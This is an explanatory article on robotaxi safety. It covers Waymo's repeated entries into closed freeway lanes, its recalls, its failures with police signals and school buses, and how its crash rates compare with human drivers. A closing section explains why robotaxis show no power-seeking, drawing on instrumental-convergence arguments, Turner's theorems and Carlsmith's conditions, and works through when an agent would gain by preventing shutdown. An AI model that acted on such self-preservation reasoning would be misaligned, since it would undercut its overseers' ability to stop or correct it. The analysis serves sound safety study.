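In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks, supervising operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency. Uber had kept the Volvo's own emergency braking off while the automated system drove. The company later removed the one-second pause and changed how the software tracked objects.

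### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo's cars have a much better record with pedestrians than Uber's test cars had. The most persistent problem with Waymo's cars in 2026 was that they entered closed freeway lanes, at least 24 times in seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Where | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Phoenix | Waymo began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5 | Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
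| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed freeway lanes, including Highway 101 | No general halt before 9 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed freeway lanes | California's order of 11 November, a national pause, and a recall of 4,488 cars |

Waymo reported the spring figures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking off the lane next to them. The recall covered the fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver.

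The report Waymo first sent to NHTSA on 17 June only outlined the remedy, but the amended version of 2 July gives details. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It started installing the software on 16 June, began reopening freeways to its cars on 25 June, and finished installing it on 29 June.

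Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the first case, the car left its operational design domain without detecting that it had done so. In the second, it may have recognised the cones and still rated driving between them as the better option.

A planner that adds up weighted penalties can easily make this mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 50 for entering a closed lane and 1,000,000 for a collision, and that a truck merging ahead creates a collision risk of 1 in 10,000. Staying in its lane then carries an expected penalty of 100, so the car drives between the cones into the closed lane. If engineers raise the closed-lane penalty to 200, the car stays in its lane. But a collision risk of 1 in 4,000 would raise the expected penalty for staying to 250, and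 the car would enter the closed lane again. A fixed ban on closed lanes would prevent this, but it would also forbid swerving into an empty closed lane when that might avoid a serious crash. Waymo has not published its weights, but it describes part of the remedy with the phrase "more appropriately prioritize", which sounds more like changing a weight than adding a ban.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that there were eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. This confirms the total of 11 in other coverage, and all 11 came after Waymo had installed the June remedy. The eight presumably include the three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Some Waymo cars were still on freeways four days after Burlingame, whereas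 in May the company had restricted freeway driving the day after the entries.

The California DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited repeated entries into active work zones. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. The DMV therefore seems to have given more weight to the repetition than to any single entry.

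Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. Aguilar Prieto lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where its cars had been using freeways. Waymo had no freeway service in Texas at the time of the June recall, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). It therefore added Austin after the recall, relying on a remedy that turned out to be incomplete.

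On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars, which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet, including the sixth-generation cars that the June recall left out. As of 30 November there was no final remedy, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo has thus shrunk the domain again while it works on the software. It still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). To return to freeways without a specialist, Waymo will have to show that its cars can handle emergency scenes as well as construction zones.

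At least 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days. Robotaxis running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones until someone corrects the map or the closure ends. Human drivers also follow one another into closed lanes, but they differ in eyesight, caution and local knowledge. A warning from the first robotaxi could protect the others, but only if it recognised the closure.

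### Police officers and traffic breaks

Waymo's cars have had trouble with a case that the invented city specification left out, a police officer directing traffic at a crossing. On the same day as the freeway recall, the company filed another for junctions where a person controls the traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). According to a notice described in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car that had stopped for an officer's signal might not stay stopped.

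The car recognized the gesture correctly but then moved without permission. Software that replaces its plan ten times a second may be prone to this mistake. A red light stays visible for as long as it applies, but an officer may raise a hand for only two seconds. The software has to store that instruction until the officer gives another one, even if a bus passes in the meantime, because its sensors can no longer detect the gesture.

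Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November. That day, one of its cars tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it there as well.

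A traffic break resembles a hand signal in that an officer overrides the usual rules, but the officer gives the order by driving, and on a freeway rather than at a junction. The June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an otherwise ordinary stretch of road, so that improvement may never have applied.

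Hogan raises harder cases, such as an officer who directs a robotaxi onto a detour that leads to a freeway, where it isn't permitted to drive. The car must then either disobey the officer or leave its domain. People without authority also wave cars through red lights, so the software has to determine whose signals to follow.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and the stop sign on its side is extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing.

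NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure of Waymo's cars to keep waiting for school buses to two pieces of software that worked badly together. Waymo had added a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With both in place, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

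A software update had introduced the fault within an ODD that California had already approved. Neither the street nor the ODD had changed. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company corrected the software between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The school district in Austin counted more incidents, listing 19 in a November 2025 letter mentioned in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A complaint quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a car that moved off while a student was still in the road, and concludes that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". NHTSA had already begun an investigation in October 2025. In November 2026 it also opened a recall query,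 an inquiry into whether a completed recall was adequate, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

This may be partly because Waymo and NHTSA defined the problem differently. Waymo's recall concerned one mechanism, in which a car starts moving again to get out of the way. In its investigation, NHTSA asked about any car that passed a bus while the bus was preparing to load or unload, was loading or unloading, or was finishing, or at any time when its stop arm was out. A car can do this for many reasons. For example, one Waymo passed a bus because a remote assistant had given it incorrect information, which no change to the priority-vehicle feature would have prevented.

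Recalls encourage narrow fixes because the company has to describe a particular defect and then show that it has corrected it. The June freeway recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and earlier ones dealt with chains, gates, utility poles and towed vehicles. Fixing each problem as it appears improves the cars, but it is weak evidence of how they will handle the next problem unless the company also tests problems similar to the one it has just fixed.

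### Instructions that last for minutes

In all of these cases except Tempe and the flood, a person had temporarily changed the rules of the road with cones, a hand signal, a patrol car or a stop arm. The car could lose permission to proceed while the lane, light and weather all stayed within the ODD. It can check most ODD conditions with a sensor or a map, but to follow an instruction it has to work out who gave it, whom it applies to and when it ends.

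Maps help only with the slower changes. A contractor can announce a lane closure days ahead, and after April Waymo relied partly on better information about planned closures. A traffic break may be over in minutes and a school bus stop in less than one, so the instruction would expire before anyone had updated a map.

The car also can't simply choose the most cautious option. An officer may be waving it through a red light to let a fire engine past, and if the car doesn't move, it blocks the way. Waymo built its feature for priority vehicles for that reason. After its collision, Cruise's car faced a similar choice and moved when it should have stayed still.

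A further suspicion is that the software is most confident exactly where it is wrong. The Phoenix entries fit this well, since the cars went past closure signs without recognising them. Other cases fit badly:

- In Tempe, the software changed its mind about Herzberg repeatedly, which is close to the opposite of confidence.
- On the flooded road, it detected the danger, slowed down and kept going.
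- At the school buses, it recognised that it should stop, and then found a reason to move.
- In the Bay Area in May, a passenger thought the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is one rider's impression, but it doesn't sound like a car that saw nothing unusual.

Waymo's filings give no confidence scores, so nobody outside the company can confirm how certain the software was. The evidence suggests that overconfidence explains some of the failures, but that in more of them the software detected a warning sign and gave it too little weight. When the software detects nothing wrong, it needs outside information, such as a message from the road crew. Failures of the second kind call for a rule that makes the car slow down, stop or ask for help when the software is uncertain. Such a rule can cause delays, as when cars waited for confirmation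 during San Francisco's power cut.

### "No injuries or collisions"

Waymo replied to the California order that the encounters on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It later said the same of all the closed-lane events in the November recall. This is relevant evidence, because a car in the wrong lane can still detect people and brake for them. Waymo made a similar point about its sensors in the school bus filing. Hogan, who supports the freeway pause, also doubts that the attempt to pass the police would have ended very badly.

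But 11 entries without a collision prove little. If each entry had a probability p of ending in a collision, the chance of none in 11 would be (1 − p)¹¹, which is about 5% when p is 0.24. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in nearly one entry out of four. The true rate is probably far lower, but that can't be established from the count alone. Cars that enter the same closure on the same night also face similar conditions, so they provide less evidence than 11 independent cases would.

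Speed matters as well. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a parked truck 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 65 mph. Even if the car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it reaches the worker at about 35 mph. From 30 mph it would stop in 15 metres. Road workers also behave differently from pedestrians beside live traffic, because they expect the cones to keep cars out. They may stand with their backs to the lane or reverse a machine across it.

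A substantial likelihood of injury is enough for an imminent hazard, so the DMV could act before anyone was hurt. Waymo's reply shows that no one had been hurt on Highway 101, but it does not address the DMV's complaint that Waymo's cars kept entering closures after the company had corrected them. The reply also omits the hand-signal recall, which followed a collision.

Collisions in closed lanes are too rare to show soon whether the next remedy works. The share of encountered closures that the cars enter is a more useful measure. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 30,000 closures without entering any for the company to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Those closures would also have to differ from the ones in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Burlingame, or the company could produce another fix that works only for the cases it already knows.

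## What the crash record shows, and in which conditions

Waymo reported no collisions when its cars entered closed freeway lanes, so those failures do not appear in its crash statistics. The statistics are still the best evidence of how safely driverless cars drive. They show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas. They do not cover freeways or snow, and they are too sparse to show whether the cars reduce deaths.

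### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the vehicle. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

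Those percentages imply about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and 3 serious crashes instead of 58. Chance can strongly affect a count as small as three, so the long-run average over that distance could be nearly nine, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

The table gives injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, when Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
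|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |

By June, the overall rates had fallen slightly, to 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. By March, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 340, and 73 rear-end crashes, compared with a predicted 139. Kusano and colleagues (2025), whose peer-reviewed method Waymo still uses, sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles into 11 types and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

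### A child struck in Santa Monica

Waymo's statistics count every injury crash equally, whoever was at fault. One happened on 23 January 2026 near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling empty at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

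Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, a 6 mph impact has less than a fifth of the energy of a 14 mph one.

Waymo's estimate concerns how well the car braked, not whether it should have been going more slowly. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days after the crash into whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. A small difference in speed could have mattered. For a given braking force and distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount, which by Waymo's figures was at least:

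17² − 6² = 253

A car going slower than about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her if it had begun braking at the same point. The road's 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet short of where the car hit her.

The crash also shows why human and robotaxi records are hard to compare. Waymo reported a minor injury to NHTSA, but the police reported none after first responders examined the girl, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). If a human driver had hit her, the police data might not have included an injury crash.

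### Adjusting for location and unreported crashes

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the mileage estimates cover every vehicle, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

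Waymo then adjusts for location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives four-fifths of its miles downtown needs a higher benchmark:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of 32% of injury crashes, so the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68. Without this correction, the March benchmark would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 73%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

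Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

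One study started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents in which the automation was not driving left 736 crashes. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They counted 159 crashes as reportable, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% below.

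| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The table uses the Austin figure from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while the study gives 3% above the human rate. Both figures depend on two crashes in 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate of 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its June figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

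The modest result in San Francisco may be due more to the comparison than to how the cars drove. Waymo operated mainly in the city itself during the study, while the human figures cover a much larger area that includes Oakland. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for this. They also note that official mileage for San Francisco and Phoenix changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

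The study found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's own figures are much higher, at 0.71 and 3.91, because Waymo includes minor alleged injuries and raises the human benchmark to match. The two approaches give almost the same percentage reduction, which is good evidence that the result does not come from how either one handles unreported crashes.

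### Which conditions the record covers

Both comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo's cars did not use them without a human driver during the IIHS study period, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles to compare. The 82% reduction is therefore not evidence that its cars are safe on freeways, where California has barred them. In the places that IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways.

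Even with freeways excluded, roads with limits above 45 mph accounted for at least 20% of the human crashes in the IIHS comparison and none of Waymo's. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive a larger share of their miles in the dark than people do. Neither group's mileage is broken down by lighting, so the difference does not show that Waymo's cars drive worse at night.

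The same problem applies to weather. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on wet roads, which is too few to conclude much about rain. The overall rate would also show little. If 1% of a fleet's miles were in heavy rain and its injury rate there were ten times as high, the overall rate would rise by only 9%.

Crash rates also leave out harm that occurs without a collision. When Waymo cars blocked an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut, the delay did not count toward the company's crash total.

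### Predicting crashes in another city

Insurers have to price coverage for a robotaxi service in a new city before it has any record there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines how far experience elsewhere can help. It uses data on 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The data include minor crashes and count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

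Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, San Francisco 7.0, Los Angeles 7.2 and Austin 10.2, although about 99% of the reports listed the same software version. At the combined rate for the other three cities, 7.4, Phoenix would have had 345 crashes over its 46.6 million miles, but it had 134. Austin would have had 38 at the combined rate for the other three cities, but it had 74.

Actuaries deal with thin local data by giving a city's own record a weight Z, between 0 and 1:

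estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Phoenix's own record gets a weight of 0.46, while Austin's, which covers far fewer miles, gets 0.12. Austin's estimate is therefore 0.12 × 10.15 + 0.88 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles, much closer to the average than to its own record. A city with no local miles has a weight of zero, so its estimate is the average.

For such cities, Jang's model borrows from places with similar streets, population and past crashes. Its 95% ranges are extremely wide:

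- Denver: 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles
- Boston: 0.14 to 8.3
- Miami: 0.05 to 11.3

The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom. The middle estimates, around one crash per million miles, look too low compared with the 5.6 observed across the four existing cities, so the widths of the ranges are more informative. Those widths depend partly on the model's starting assumptions, which Jang had already narrowed because a common default gave even wider ranges.

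Waymo's advantage over human drivers may carry over to new cities better than its crash rate does. It had fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in all five areas, including Atlanta, the newest. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who thinks this consistency strengthens the conclusions. The consistency is a good reason to expect some benefit in another city with similar roads and weather, but a much weaker reason to expect one in snow. Snow is rare in all five areas and common in Denver, one of Waymo's newer markets.

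### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to measure their rate. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives the 3/n rule: if there are no deaths in n miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile.

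The US death rate was 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023. To show that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would need:

n = 3 / (1.26 / 100,000,000) ≈ 240 million miles without a death

Each death raises the requirement, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one death, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

| Deaths | Miles needed to match 1.26 per 100 million | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million |
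|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 1.1 |
| 1 | 380 million | 1.7 |
| 2 | 500 million | 2.3 |
| 3 | 620 million | 2.9 |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore be just enough if nobody had died, but too few after a single death. Deaths caused by other drivers count, since the national rate includes them too. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its count of about three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so there should have been between zero and three fatal crashes, unless some police reports were still missing.

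A very safe fleet can easily fail this test. If its true death rate were 80% below the national one, it would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 240 million miles. It would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles without a death to demonstrate an 80% reduction, which would take nearly six years at 4 million miles a week.

The mileage needed to show that a fleet matches human drivers also depends on the benchmark. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads and counts each death once. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, counting every vehicle in each crash. Against that rate, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The study found no fatal driverless crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 involvements over Waymo's 50 million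 miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

If experience in one domain does not count in another, a company's mileage total starts again at zero in each new domain. A company that drove a million freeway miles a week would need to go more than four and a half years without a death to match the national freeway death rate.

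### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and it writes the crash reports, publishes the mileage and produces much of the research. Outsiders can check part of this work, since Waymo publishes the list of crashes behind its results and journal reviewers examined the method. IIHS funded its own study, but two of its researchers had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff, and the study relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions.

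Those descriptions can be misleading. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to read companies' accounts of their crashes. Contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes, but the model recognised this in only seven. The IIHS result could still hold despite many such errors. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report.

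Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Removing half the human injury crashes from the March benchmark, but none of the miles, would still leave Waymo's rate 64% lower. Newer cars do not explain the gap either. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over about 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models.

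Robotaxis also have fewer people inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Jang's study of crash types estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

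Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did with human drivers, though the margin of error just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Robotaxis may cause some crashes by braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, but a simpler explanation for the smaller reduction is that a car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

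None of these rates applies to other companies, because Waymo was the only one to publish the mileage that IIHS needed. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, nearly all in 2023, but the researchers had no mileage from which to calculate a rate. Jang's study needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. It covers all the companies that file federal crash reports, and finds that single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But the mix doesn't show how often the vehicles crash, since a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

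## Why robotaxis show no power-seeking

Robotaxis have hit people, blocked ambulances and driven into closed lanes. These failures came from errors in perception and priorities, and from a shortage of remote staff. No robotaxi is known to have sought power, by which researchers mean acquiring resources, gaining influence or protecting itself from shutdown because these would help it reach its goals. This needs explaining because an influential argument holds that capable agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power.

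### The argument that capable agents seek power

An agent that books flights and an agent that proves theorems have different goals, but both would do better with more money and computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the pattern instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes Bostrom's claim that some aims help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats, is self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added keeping options open.

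Turner and colleagues proved part of this as a theorem. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

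The power of a state is roughly how much reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, or 3/4 if it can pick the best of three.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future and can either shut down or end up in one of three other states. For any reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state produces a function that makes staying on best. Any of the four states could have the highest reward, and staying on is best in three of those four cases. With 999 other states instead of three, staying on is best in 999 of 1,000 cases.

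This tendency depends on how much the agent values future rewards. In one of the paper's examples, going right leads to more options later than going left. If only the next reward counts, and every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best. Some of the other results hold at any discount rate, but they require a stricter symmetry, in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other.

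In the theorem, "most" refers to rearrangements of a reward function, but engineers do not choose rewards by rearranging them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They also limit their proof to optimal policies in finite worlds, and say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal policies to many kinds of decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes.

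### Philosophers who doubt it

Some philosophers think the instrumental convergence thesis is too weak to support the conclusions drawn from it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor theorems such as Turner's establish. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow objects that randomly selected desires would bias an agent towards certain choices but not guarantee any of them. *The Veto Variable* replies that its own argument, that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, does not depend on how goals are distributed. But it concedes that an incentive of unknown size does not amount to a prediction.

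Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, whether a robotaxi has more power with a full battery in the suburbs or half a battery downtown depends on where the next rider is. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a robotaxi does not have.

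If the doubters are right, a robotaxi's lack of power-seeking needs little explanation. Supporters of the argument would not expect a robotaxi to seek power either, because they usually say the argument holds only under certain conditions, which a robotaxi does not meet.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers only systems that meet a well-known set of preconditions for power-seeking: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds situational awareness. Carlsmith's report puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later.

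| Condition | What it requires | Does a robotaxi meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion | No |
| Agentic planning | Making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using models of the world | Yes, but only for driving |
| Strategic awareness | Planning with a reasonably accurate model of what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve | No |
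| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is an AI, and whether it is in training or in use | No sign of it |

Even if a car drove better than most people, it would not meet the first condition, because skill at driving brings little influence over anything else. A fleet is a slightly harder case. Anyone who could command thousands of cars at once would have some power over a city, as the trouble caused by stalled cars during San Francisco's power cut suggests. That power would belong to whoever gave the commands, not to any single car.

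Of the conditions, robotaxis come closest to fully meeting the second, because their planners compare possible actions using predictions about other road users. A system can evidently plan this way without seeking power.

Carlsmith also distinguishes passive damage, such as that from a plane crash, from the damage done by a power-seeking agent, which would work against the people trying to contain it. Robotaxi accidents are passive in this sense. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because its software had misclassified the collision, not because it was resisting anyone's attempt to help her.

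These conditions describe what a robotaxi lacks but don't identify which design choices are responsible. The six plausible candidates are a short planning horizon, no model of its overseers, few controls, an objective that applies to one trajectory at a time, no learning during a trip, and narrow training.

### What a horizon of seconds rules out

Suppose an agent faces a 1% chance of an interruption that would cost it the whole period it plans for, and it can prevent the interruption by spending 60 seconds. Prevention pays if:

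(p₀ − p₁) × T > c

Here p₀ is the chance of interruption without prevention (0.01 in this example), p₁ is the chance with prevention (0), T is the length of the period, and c is the time prevention takes (60 seconds).

| Period | Expected loss without prevention | Is it worth 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds | No |
| 20-minute ride | 12 seconds | No |
| 100 minutes | 60 seconds | Break-even |
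| 8 hours | 288 seconds | Yes |

Preventing an interruption is never worthwhile over eight seconds, since even a certain interruption would lose only eight seconds. Over eight hours, prevention saves far more time than it takes. If the interruption came at a random moment instead of at the start, the expected loss would be 144 seconds, and prevention would still be worthwhile.

However, a short horizon rules out only precautions that take up too much of it. Even a planner that looks eight seconds ahead would benefit from preventing an interruption if doing so took a twentieth of a second. A planner that penalises lost progress could drive onto the shoulder to get past the police, as a Waymo car did on Interstate 280, without representing police authority at all. The manoeuvre might have looked to an onlooker like resistance to control, but such a planner might well have tried it around a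 fallen tree too, whereas an agent that was trying to avoid control would treat the police and the tree differently.

A network trained by reinforcement learning on whole simulated trips can favour actions that bring benefits minutes later, even if the planner predicts only eight seconds ahead while driving.

### Overseers, shutdown and the controls of a car

A long horizon isn't enough to make an agent resist interruption either. The agent must also represent the interruption and have an action that it expects to prevent it. If its model has no variable for the interruption, p₀ and p₁ are the same in every calculation it makes, so the left side of the formula is zero and the agent expects no benefit from preventing the interruption, however long its horizon.

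As far as developers have described it, a robotaxi's driving software predicts only what nearby road users will do, not whether a manager will withdraw the car from service, whether a regulator will suspend a permit, or what the next software release will change. When Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in November, the route planner presumably received a smaller set of permitted roads and planned within it. It could not connect that change with anything the cars had done.

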